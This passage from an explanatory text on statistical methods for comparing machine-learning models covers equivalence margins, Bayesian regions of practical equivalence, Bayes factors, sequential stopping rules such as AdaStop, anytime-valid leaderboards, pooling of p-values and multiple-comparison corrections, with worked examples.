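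Critics can fairly object that equivalence depends on a subjective choice of margin. Tomek and colleagues reply that scientific inference always depends on context, and that stating and justifying a margin lets others scrutinize it. A reader who disagrees with the margin can compare the 90 percent interval with a different margin, but only if the paper reports the interval and not just "equivalent, p < 0.05".

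### Equal averages, different answers

An equivalence test covers only the quantity tested, which is usually an average. Singh compared two methods of compressing the same language model to 4-bit numbers, using 1,000 mathematics problems and five different samples of the text that the methods use to set their rounding. The average accuracies were only 0.58 points apart because most of the differences between the methods cancelled out. 9.1 percent of answers were right under one method and wrong under the other, and 8.5 percent were the reverse.

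Models with the same accuracy often get different questions right. Across 1,707 published comparisons between a model and a changed version of it, the share of questions on which they differed was typically about five times the gap in accuracy. In 145 of these comparisons the accuracies were identical, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right.

Averages over several test sets can hide differences in the same way. In Knopov and Shvai's comparison of two training methods, the overall gap of 0.0056 was an average over five collections of unfamiliar images. The first method trailed by 0.028 on one collection and led by 0.012 on another, and both gaps were larger than the 0.01 margin.

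Equivalent average scores are acceptable to a team choosing a model for its overall accuracy, but a team whose software depends on a model's particular answers needs to know how often a replacement will change them. Singh recommends reporting the share of changed answers next to the accuracy gap. A claim that two models match on every subject needs a separate margin and test for each subject.

### The region of practical equivalence

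A Bayesian analysis gives probabilities for the true difference between two models. Researchers start with a *prior*, a distribution describing how plausible each difference was before the experiment, and combine it with the scores to get a *posterior*, which describes how plausible each difference is afterwards. Benavoli and colleagues recommended this approach for comparing classifiers in 2017, and Williams follows them.

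To judge equality, researchers define a *region of practical equivalence*, which plays the same role as the margin. They add up the posterior probability inside the region and on each side of it. If at least 95 percent lies inside, they judge the methods practically equivalent. If at least 95 percent lies on one side, they judge one method practically better. Otherwise they leave the question open.

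For the Half-Cheetah comparison, suppose the region runs from −500 to 500 points and the prior treats every difference as equally plausible. The posterior after five runs of each variant is approximately the t-distribution used for the confidence interval. It gives a 12 percent probability that the variants are practically equal, 86 percent that parameter noise is better by more than 500 points, and 2 percent that it is worse by more than 500. None of these reaches 95 percent. The ten-run experiment on its own gives a 97 percent probability that parameter noise is better by more than 500 points.

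These figures give the probability that two methods perform about equally well, which people often wrongly try to get from a p-value. They also depend on the prior. If someone expects, from similar experiments, that differences between variants scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 500 points, the probability of practical equality after five runs is about 56 percent, not 12. After ten runs, the probabilities under the two priors are still far apart, at 29 and 3 percent.

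Defenders of the Bayesian approach can reply that the prior is at least visible and that others can replace it. With enough runs, any reasonable prior gives nearly the same answer, but with only a few, researchers should report the result under several priors, because a single probability would suggest more certainty than the evidence supports.

### The Bayes factor

The *Bayes factor* compares two hypotheses by how well each predicted the scores. A Bayes factor of 10 to 1 for a difference means the scores were ten times as probable under the hypothesis of a difference as under the hypothesis of no difference. Unlike a p-value, it can also support the hypothesis of no difference.

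An exact calculation requires a prior for the size of the difference. A common shortcut uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a measure of how well a hypothesis fits the data with a penalty for each quantity it has to estimate. For two groups with equal numbers of runs and N runs in total, this gives

Bayes factor for a difference ≈ (1 + t² / (N − 2))^(N/2) / √N

In the five-run Half-Cheetah comparison, t is 1.85 and N is 10. The numerator of the Bayes factor is about 6.0, which measures how much better the scores fit when the two averages are allowed to differ. Dividing by √10, the penalty for letting them differ, gives a Bayes factor of about 1.9 to 1 in favor of a difference. Someone who started at even odds would move to a 65 percent probability that the variants differ, so these ten training runs provide very little information. With ten runs of each variant, the Bayes factor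 is about 9 to 1.

The formula also shows that strong evidence for no difference takes many runs. Even if the observed gap is exactly zero, the numerator is 1 and the Bayes factor for no difference is only √N. Ten runs in total therefore give at most about 3 to 1 for no difference, and reaching 10 to 1 takes at least 100 runs. For Devstral-2 at its two temperatures, 20 runs give about 4 to 1.

The main objection to using a Bayes factor is that the result depends on which differences are assumed plausible under the alternative hypothesis. The BIC shortcut makes this choice implicitly, using a prior about as informative as a single run. If the alternative instead allows differences with a standard deviation of 10,000 points, several times the reward that either variant earns, the same Half-Cheetah scores favor no difference by about 2.4 to 1. This happens because the alternative then gives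 much of its probability to differences far larger than the one observed. Researchers can answer the objection by basing the alternative on past experiments and reporting how the Bayes factor changes under other alternatives. BIC is also a large-sample approximation, so a figure from ten runs is rough.

Another objection is that two different methods almost never have a true difference of exactly zero. With few runs this hardly matters, since a tiny difference and no difference would produce nearly the same scores. With many runs, a test against exactly zero can correctly detect a difference too small to matter in practice. On MNLI, the 25 pairs of models trained with different learning rates give a Bayes factor of thousands to one in favor of a difference, while the equivalence test shows that this difference is less than 1 point.

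## What changes when more runs or more benchmarks are added?

Running more seeds is a natural next step after a non-significant result. But if a team tests again after every batch and stops at the first significant result, its false-alarm rate rises above the stated significance level.

Suppose a lab compares 1,000 pairs of equally good methods at a significance level of 0.05, with five runs of each method. About 50 pairs give a significant result, and the lab stops testing those. It then adds five runs of each method for the other 950 pairs and tests all ten runs together. About 33 more pairs now give a significant result. The lab reports about 83 false positives, a rate of about 8 percent.

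The false-positive rate rises because the measured gap between two equally good methods, in standard errors, drifts up and down as runs accumulate. Each extra test is another chance to find the gap past the significance threshold, and the lab stops only when that happens. The table gives the false-positive rates for equally spaced tests on normally distributed scores, and the stricter significance level that would bring the total rate back to 5 percent.

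| Looks at the data | False alarms, testing at 0.05 each time | Level per look that restores 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.0294 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.0221 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.0107 |

*Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter, gives false-positive rates of 37 percent for 100 looks and 53 percent for 1,000. Medical statisticians studied this problem long before machine-learning researchers did. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson calculated both figures in the ten-look row and insisted that a trial's protocol should fix the number and timing of the looks.

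### Fresh runs or a stricter threshold

One remedy is to test only new runs. The p-value from the second experiment is then valid because it does not use the scores that prompted the experiment. But a lab that would have announced a significant first result has had two chances of a false alarm. If it tests at the 0.05 level each time, its overall false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.95², or almost 10 percent. It can avoid this by treating the first experiment as a pilot that it never tests, or by using a level of 0.025 in both. Either way, the second test ignores the information in the first runs.

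A *sequential test* keeps all the runs and uses a lower threshold at each look than a single test would. The table's last column gives the thresholds for the simplest version, the Pocock correction, which uses the same threshold at every look. The ten-run Half-Cheetah comparison had a recomputed p-value of about 0.011, so it would have been significant at the two-look threshold of 0.0294 even if five of the ten runs had been the original ones.

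The O'Brien–Fleming correction requires a larger gap at early looks than at later ones. With three looks, the thresholds are 3.47, 2.45 and 2.00 standard errors, whereas the Pocock correction requires 2.29 at every look. Researchers who cannot fix the looks in advance, for example because runs finish at unpredictable times, can use an *alpha-spending function*, which sets how much of the 5 percent false-positive rate they may use up as data arrive. The timing of a look must still not depend on the scores.

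*Sequential Analysis* reports that a two-look Pocock design with 90 percent power needs up to 10 percent more data than a single test. Because it can stop early, the design needs 22 percent less data on average than a single test if the difference is as large as planned, but 8 percent more if there is no difference. Researchers may also stop early for futility, when a significant result has become very unlikely.

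The rule that ended data collection cannot invalidate a Bayesian posterior because, as *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out, a posterior depends only on the prior and the data. Bayesians therefore object that adjusting for the stopping rule should be unnecessary, but a valid posterior does not limit false alarms. With a prior that treats every difference as equally plausible, the 95 percent posterior interval is practically the same as the confidence interval, so when the methods are equal, a team that stops as soon as this interval excludes zero will declare a difference as often as the table shows.

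### How AdaStop decides whether to add runs

*AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) introduces a sequential test for reinforcement learning, where each run may take days and scores rarely follow a bell curve. For two agents, the test works as follows.

1. The researchers fix the significance level α, the number of runs per batch (N) and the largest number of batches they can afford (K).
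2. They train each agent N times, and the program calculates the difference between the two agents' total scores, ignoring its sign.
3. The program reshuffles the scores between the agents and recalculates the difference, up to 10,000 times. If the agents are equivalent, the real difference should look like a typical reshuffled one.
4. It sets a boundary that at most a share α/K of the reshuffled differences reach. If the real difference is beyond the boundary, the test rejects the null hypothesis and the researchers stop.
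5. Otherwise they train another batch, and the program repeats the calculation on all the scores so far. It no longer counts reshuffles that crossed an earlier boundary, so the chances of a false alarm at the K looks add up to at most α.

With five runs per batch, six batches and α = 0.05, the test stops after five runs of each agent only if every score of one agent is higher than every score of the other. There are 126 distinct ways to split ten scores into two groups of five, and only the most extreme split is significant at the α/K threshold.

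With more than two agents, the program tests the pair with the largest difference first. If it rejects that pair's null hypothesis, it removes the pair and tests the rest against a new boundary. This keeps the chance of one or more false positives across all pairs below α.

Mathieu and colleagues measured the saving using published scores of two algorithms, SAC and TD3, on Half-Cheetah. With batches of four runs and at most five batches, AdaStop detected the difference 82 percent of the time and needed about 12 runs of each algorithm on average. Tests with a fixed number of runs needed 15 to reach 80 percent power. With two batches of two runs, the power was only 0.5 percent, so a non-significant result was almost certain whether or not the algorithms differed.

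A larger experiment used AdaStop to compare four algorithms on five simulated robots, with at most six batches of five runs. On Half-Cheetah, five runs were enough for every comparison involving SAC. The pairs that used all 30 runs were those in which AdaStop found no difference, including SAC and PPO on Hopper. The paper describes those two as performing equally, although its appendix warns that failing to reject the null hypothesis does not make it true.

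A rejection also needs careful interpretation, because AdaStop tests whether the agents' scores have the same distribution and only approximately whether they have the same average. In simulations with equal averages but differently shaped distributions, it rejected up to about 10 percent of the time when one agent's scores fell into two equal clusters, and up to 20 percent when one agent did much better in a tenth of its runs.

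### Leaderboards that anyone can check at any time

Public leaderboards have no planned final analysis, since new runs and models keep arriving. Several 2026 papers solve this with an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence that works like a gambler's money. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets on model A beating model B, at odds that are fair or unfavourable if A is no better. If A is no better, the gambler's money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) states the general rule that researchers may reject the null hypothesis whenever the evidence reaches 1/α, no matter when or why they stop.

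*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ten open models over repeated runs. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the ranking from a single run differed from the 20-run ranking in 9 of 20 cases. The paper's method settled 41 of the 45 pairs of models after two runs of each model. It lists the remaining pairs as "unresolved", which is a better label than "tied". The pairs among three closely matched models were still unresolved after 20 runs.

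The guarantee covers repeated runs on a fixed set of questions, not performance on new ones. The saving also shrinks when models perform similarly. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, notes that telling two similar models apart may take almost the full benchmark.

### How non-significant results add up

A team can also add benchmarks instead of runs. Suppose a new method beats the old one on five benchmarks, each time with a one-sided p-value of 0.10. None of the results is significant at 0.05, but together they are strong evidence. *Stouffer's method* converts each p-value into the number of standard errors it represents, z, and combines them:

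combined z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_k) / √k

A one-sided p-value of 0.10 corresponds to 1.28 standard errors. Combining five such results gives 5 × 1.28 / √5, or 2.87, which has a p-value of about 0.002. Luck might explain one lead of this size, but it would rarely produce five in the same direction.

This calculation assumes that the five results are independent. They are not independent if the team trained one set of models and tested them on every benchmark, because a lucky seed can raise all five scores. If each pair of results has correlation ρ, the divisor becomes √(k + k(k − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.5, the combined value is 6.41 / √15, or 1.65, and the p-value rises to about 0.05. At that correlation, adding any number of such benchmarks could not bring the p-value below 0.035. New training runs for each benchmark would remove this source of correlation.

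The team also has to include every benchmark it tried. If the new method had trailed on one of the five by 1.28 standard errors, the combined p-value would be 0.043, and leaving that benchmark out would lower it to 0.005. A significant pooled result is evidence that the new method is better on at least one benchmark, but not necessarily on all of them.

Counting how many comparisons are significant loses most of this information. A table that reports "no significant difference" five times can look like evidence that the methods are equal. Counting wins is better because it keeps the direction of each gap. Five wins out of five give a one-sided p-value of 1/32, or about 0.03. But counting wins treats a lead of 1.28 standard errors the same as a lead of 0.1.

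When each benchmark has little power, counting significant results is much less likely to detect a real improvement than pooling the benchmarks in one test. Suppose the new method is truly better, and each of five independent benchmarks has a 25 percent chance of detecting this. Most of the five will give significant results only about 10 percent of the time, whereas the pooled test will be significant about 70 percent of the time.

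Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, considers an extreme case in which algorithm A beats algorithm B on each of 1,000 data sets, but never significantly. Chance could explain any one of these wins, but not all 1,000. He concludes that counting only significant wins makes a comparison less reliable, because the 0.05 cutoff is arbitrary.

### What happens with twenty comparisons

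Testing many benchmarks or variants separately makes false alarms more likely. If a lab runs independent tests at the 0.05 level on 20 variants that are all exactly as good as the baseline, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, here 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. This reduces the chance of any false alarm to about 5 percent, but each test then misses far more real differences.

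| | Each test at 0.05 | Each test at 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any false alarm in 20 tests of equal methods | 64% | 5% |
| Standard errors needed for significance | 1.96 | 3.02 |
| Power, for a difference that one test at 0.05 detects 80% of the time | 80% | 41% |
| Probability of no difference after a non-significant result, starting from 50% | 83% | 63% |

The last row uses the same formula as before and treats that difference as the only alternative to equality. The correction makes a non-significant result much weaker evidence of equality, even though the scores are the same. Restoring the power to 80 percent would take about 90 percent more runs. With five runs of each Half-Cheetah variant, the correction would raise the smallest significant gap from 1,750 points to about 3,300.

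*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs without correction gave at least one false alarm 19 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent with a Bonferroni correction. The uncorrected rate is below the 26 percent expected from six independent tests because the pairs share models.

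He then compared six real models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly before the correction and three after it. The paper describes the two pairs that lost significance as indistinguishable from noise, although both had p-values below 0.05 and failed only the stricter corrected threshold. One of the three remaining pairs also missed that threshold, 0.0033, under a second, equally defensible analysis, which gave a p-value of 0.0034.

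The *Holm correction* gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni but misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with α divided by the number of tests, the next with α divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a software library, applied it to nine models on MMLU and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. It corrected for all 36 pairs because a ranking orders every pair. A team that only wants to know whether its new method beats three baselines needs to correct for only three comparisons, provided it chose them before seeing the scores.

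Pooling and correction give different answers because they test different claims. The five p-values of 0.10 are well above the 0.01 that Bonferroni requires, so the team cannot claim that the new method is better on any particular benchmark. The pooled p-value of 0.002 still supports the claim that it is better on at least one of the five.

### Tests across many data sets

In the tests Demšar recommends for comparing algorithms over several data sets, the sample size is the number of data sets, so adding data sets enlarges the sample. More runs on each data set make its score more reliable but do not add to the sample.

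For two algorithms, he recommends the *Wilcoxon signed-ranks test*. It ranks the data sets by the size of the difference between the algorithms, then adds up the ranks of the data sets that each algorithm won. For more than two, the *Friedman test* ranks the algorithms on each data set and checks whether their average ranks differ more than chance would allow. If they do, a follow-up test looks for the pairs responsible. The *Nemenyi test*, which compares every pair, requires the average ranks of k algorithms on N data sets to differ by at least

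critical difference = q √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

where q comes from a table and grows with k.

Demšar's example compares four versions of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, on 14 data sets. One is the standard version, and the others tune a setting called m, a setting called cf, or both. The Friedman test is significant, so the versions are not all equivalent. But whether tuning m is found to help depends on the follow-up procedure.

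| Procedure | Result for the standard version against tuned m | Verdict at the 0.05 level |
|---|---|---|
| Wilcoxon, this pair only | Smaller rank sum is 12; it must be 21 or less | Reject |
| Holm, three versions against the standard one | p = 0.019; it must be below 0.025 | Reject |
| Bonferroni–Dunn, three versions against the standard one | Ranks differ by 1.14; they must differ by 1.16 | Do not reject |
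| Nemenyi, all six pairs | Ranks differ by 1.14; they must differ by 1.25 | Do not reject |

The Nemenyi test finds no significant difference between any two versions, although the Friedman test showed that some versions differ. Demšar concludes that the Nemenyi test lacks power, not that the versions are alike. At a significance level of 0.10, the standard version is significantly worse than two of the others, but the version with tuned cf does not differ significantly from any other. Demšar rejects the idea that this version belongs to both the worse and the better group, and says the data are "not sufficient to reach any conclusion" about it.

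Later researchers have criticised the Nemenyi test. García and Herrera (2008) responded to Demšar by proposing more powerful procedures for comparing all pairs, and *MARS* (2026) notes that the test often misses real differences when there are few data sets. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) adds that the result for two methods can change when a third is added or removed. The test also doesn't account for the size of the differences. If A is far better than B on half of the data sets and slightly worse on the other half, their average ranks are equal, and a non-significant result hides a difference many users would care about.

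### Which benchmarks to add

The choice of benchmarks can decide which model comes first. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) showed this with the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks, and these produced six different winners and almost 60 different rankings of the top three. A team that tests its method on four tasks and finds no significant gain might have found one on another four.

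More recent work tries to use all the available benchmarks while controlling their influence. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, although only 10 percent of the possible model-benchmark pairs had scores. It ranked the models using ten selected benchmarks, then using the whole pool, and compared both rankings with results on held-out benchmarks. Among models with at least three scores on the selected benchmarks, using the whole pool raised the average rank correlation with the held-out results from 0.80 to 0.84.

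A larger pool gives too much weight to benchmarks that resemble each other. When Lin and Lin entered some benchmarks several times with identical scores, models moved by an average of 1.95 places in a ranking that counted every entry equally, and by 0.63 places when benchmarks with similar descriptions shared their weight. Stouffer's formula handles copies correctly if the correlation is set to 1, so five copies of a benchmark with a p-value of 0.10 combine to 0.10. Treating the copies as independent would give 0.002.
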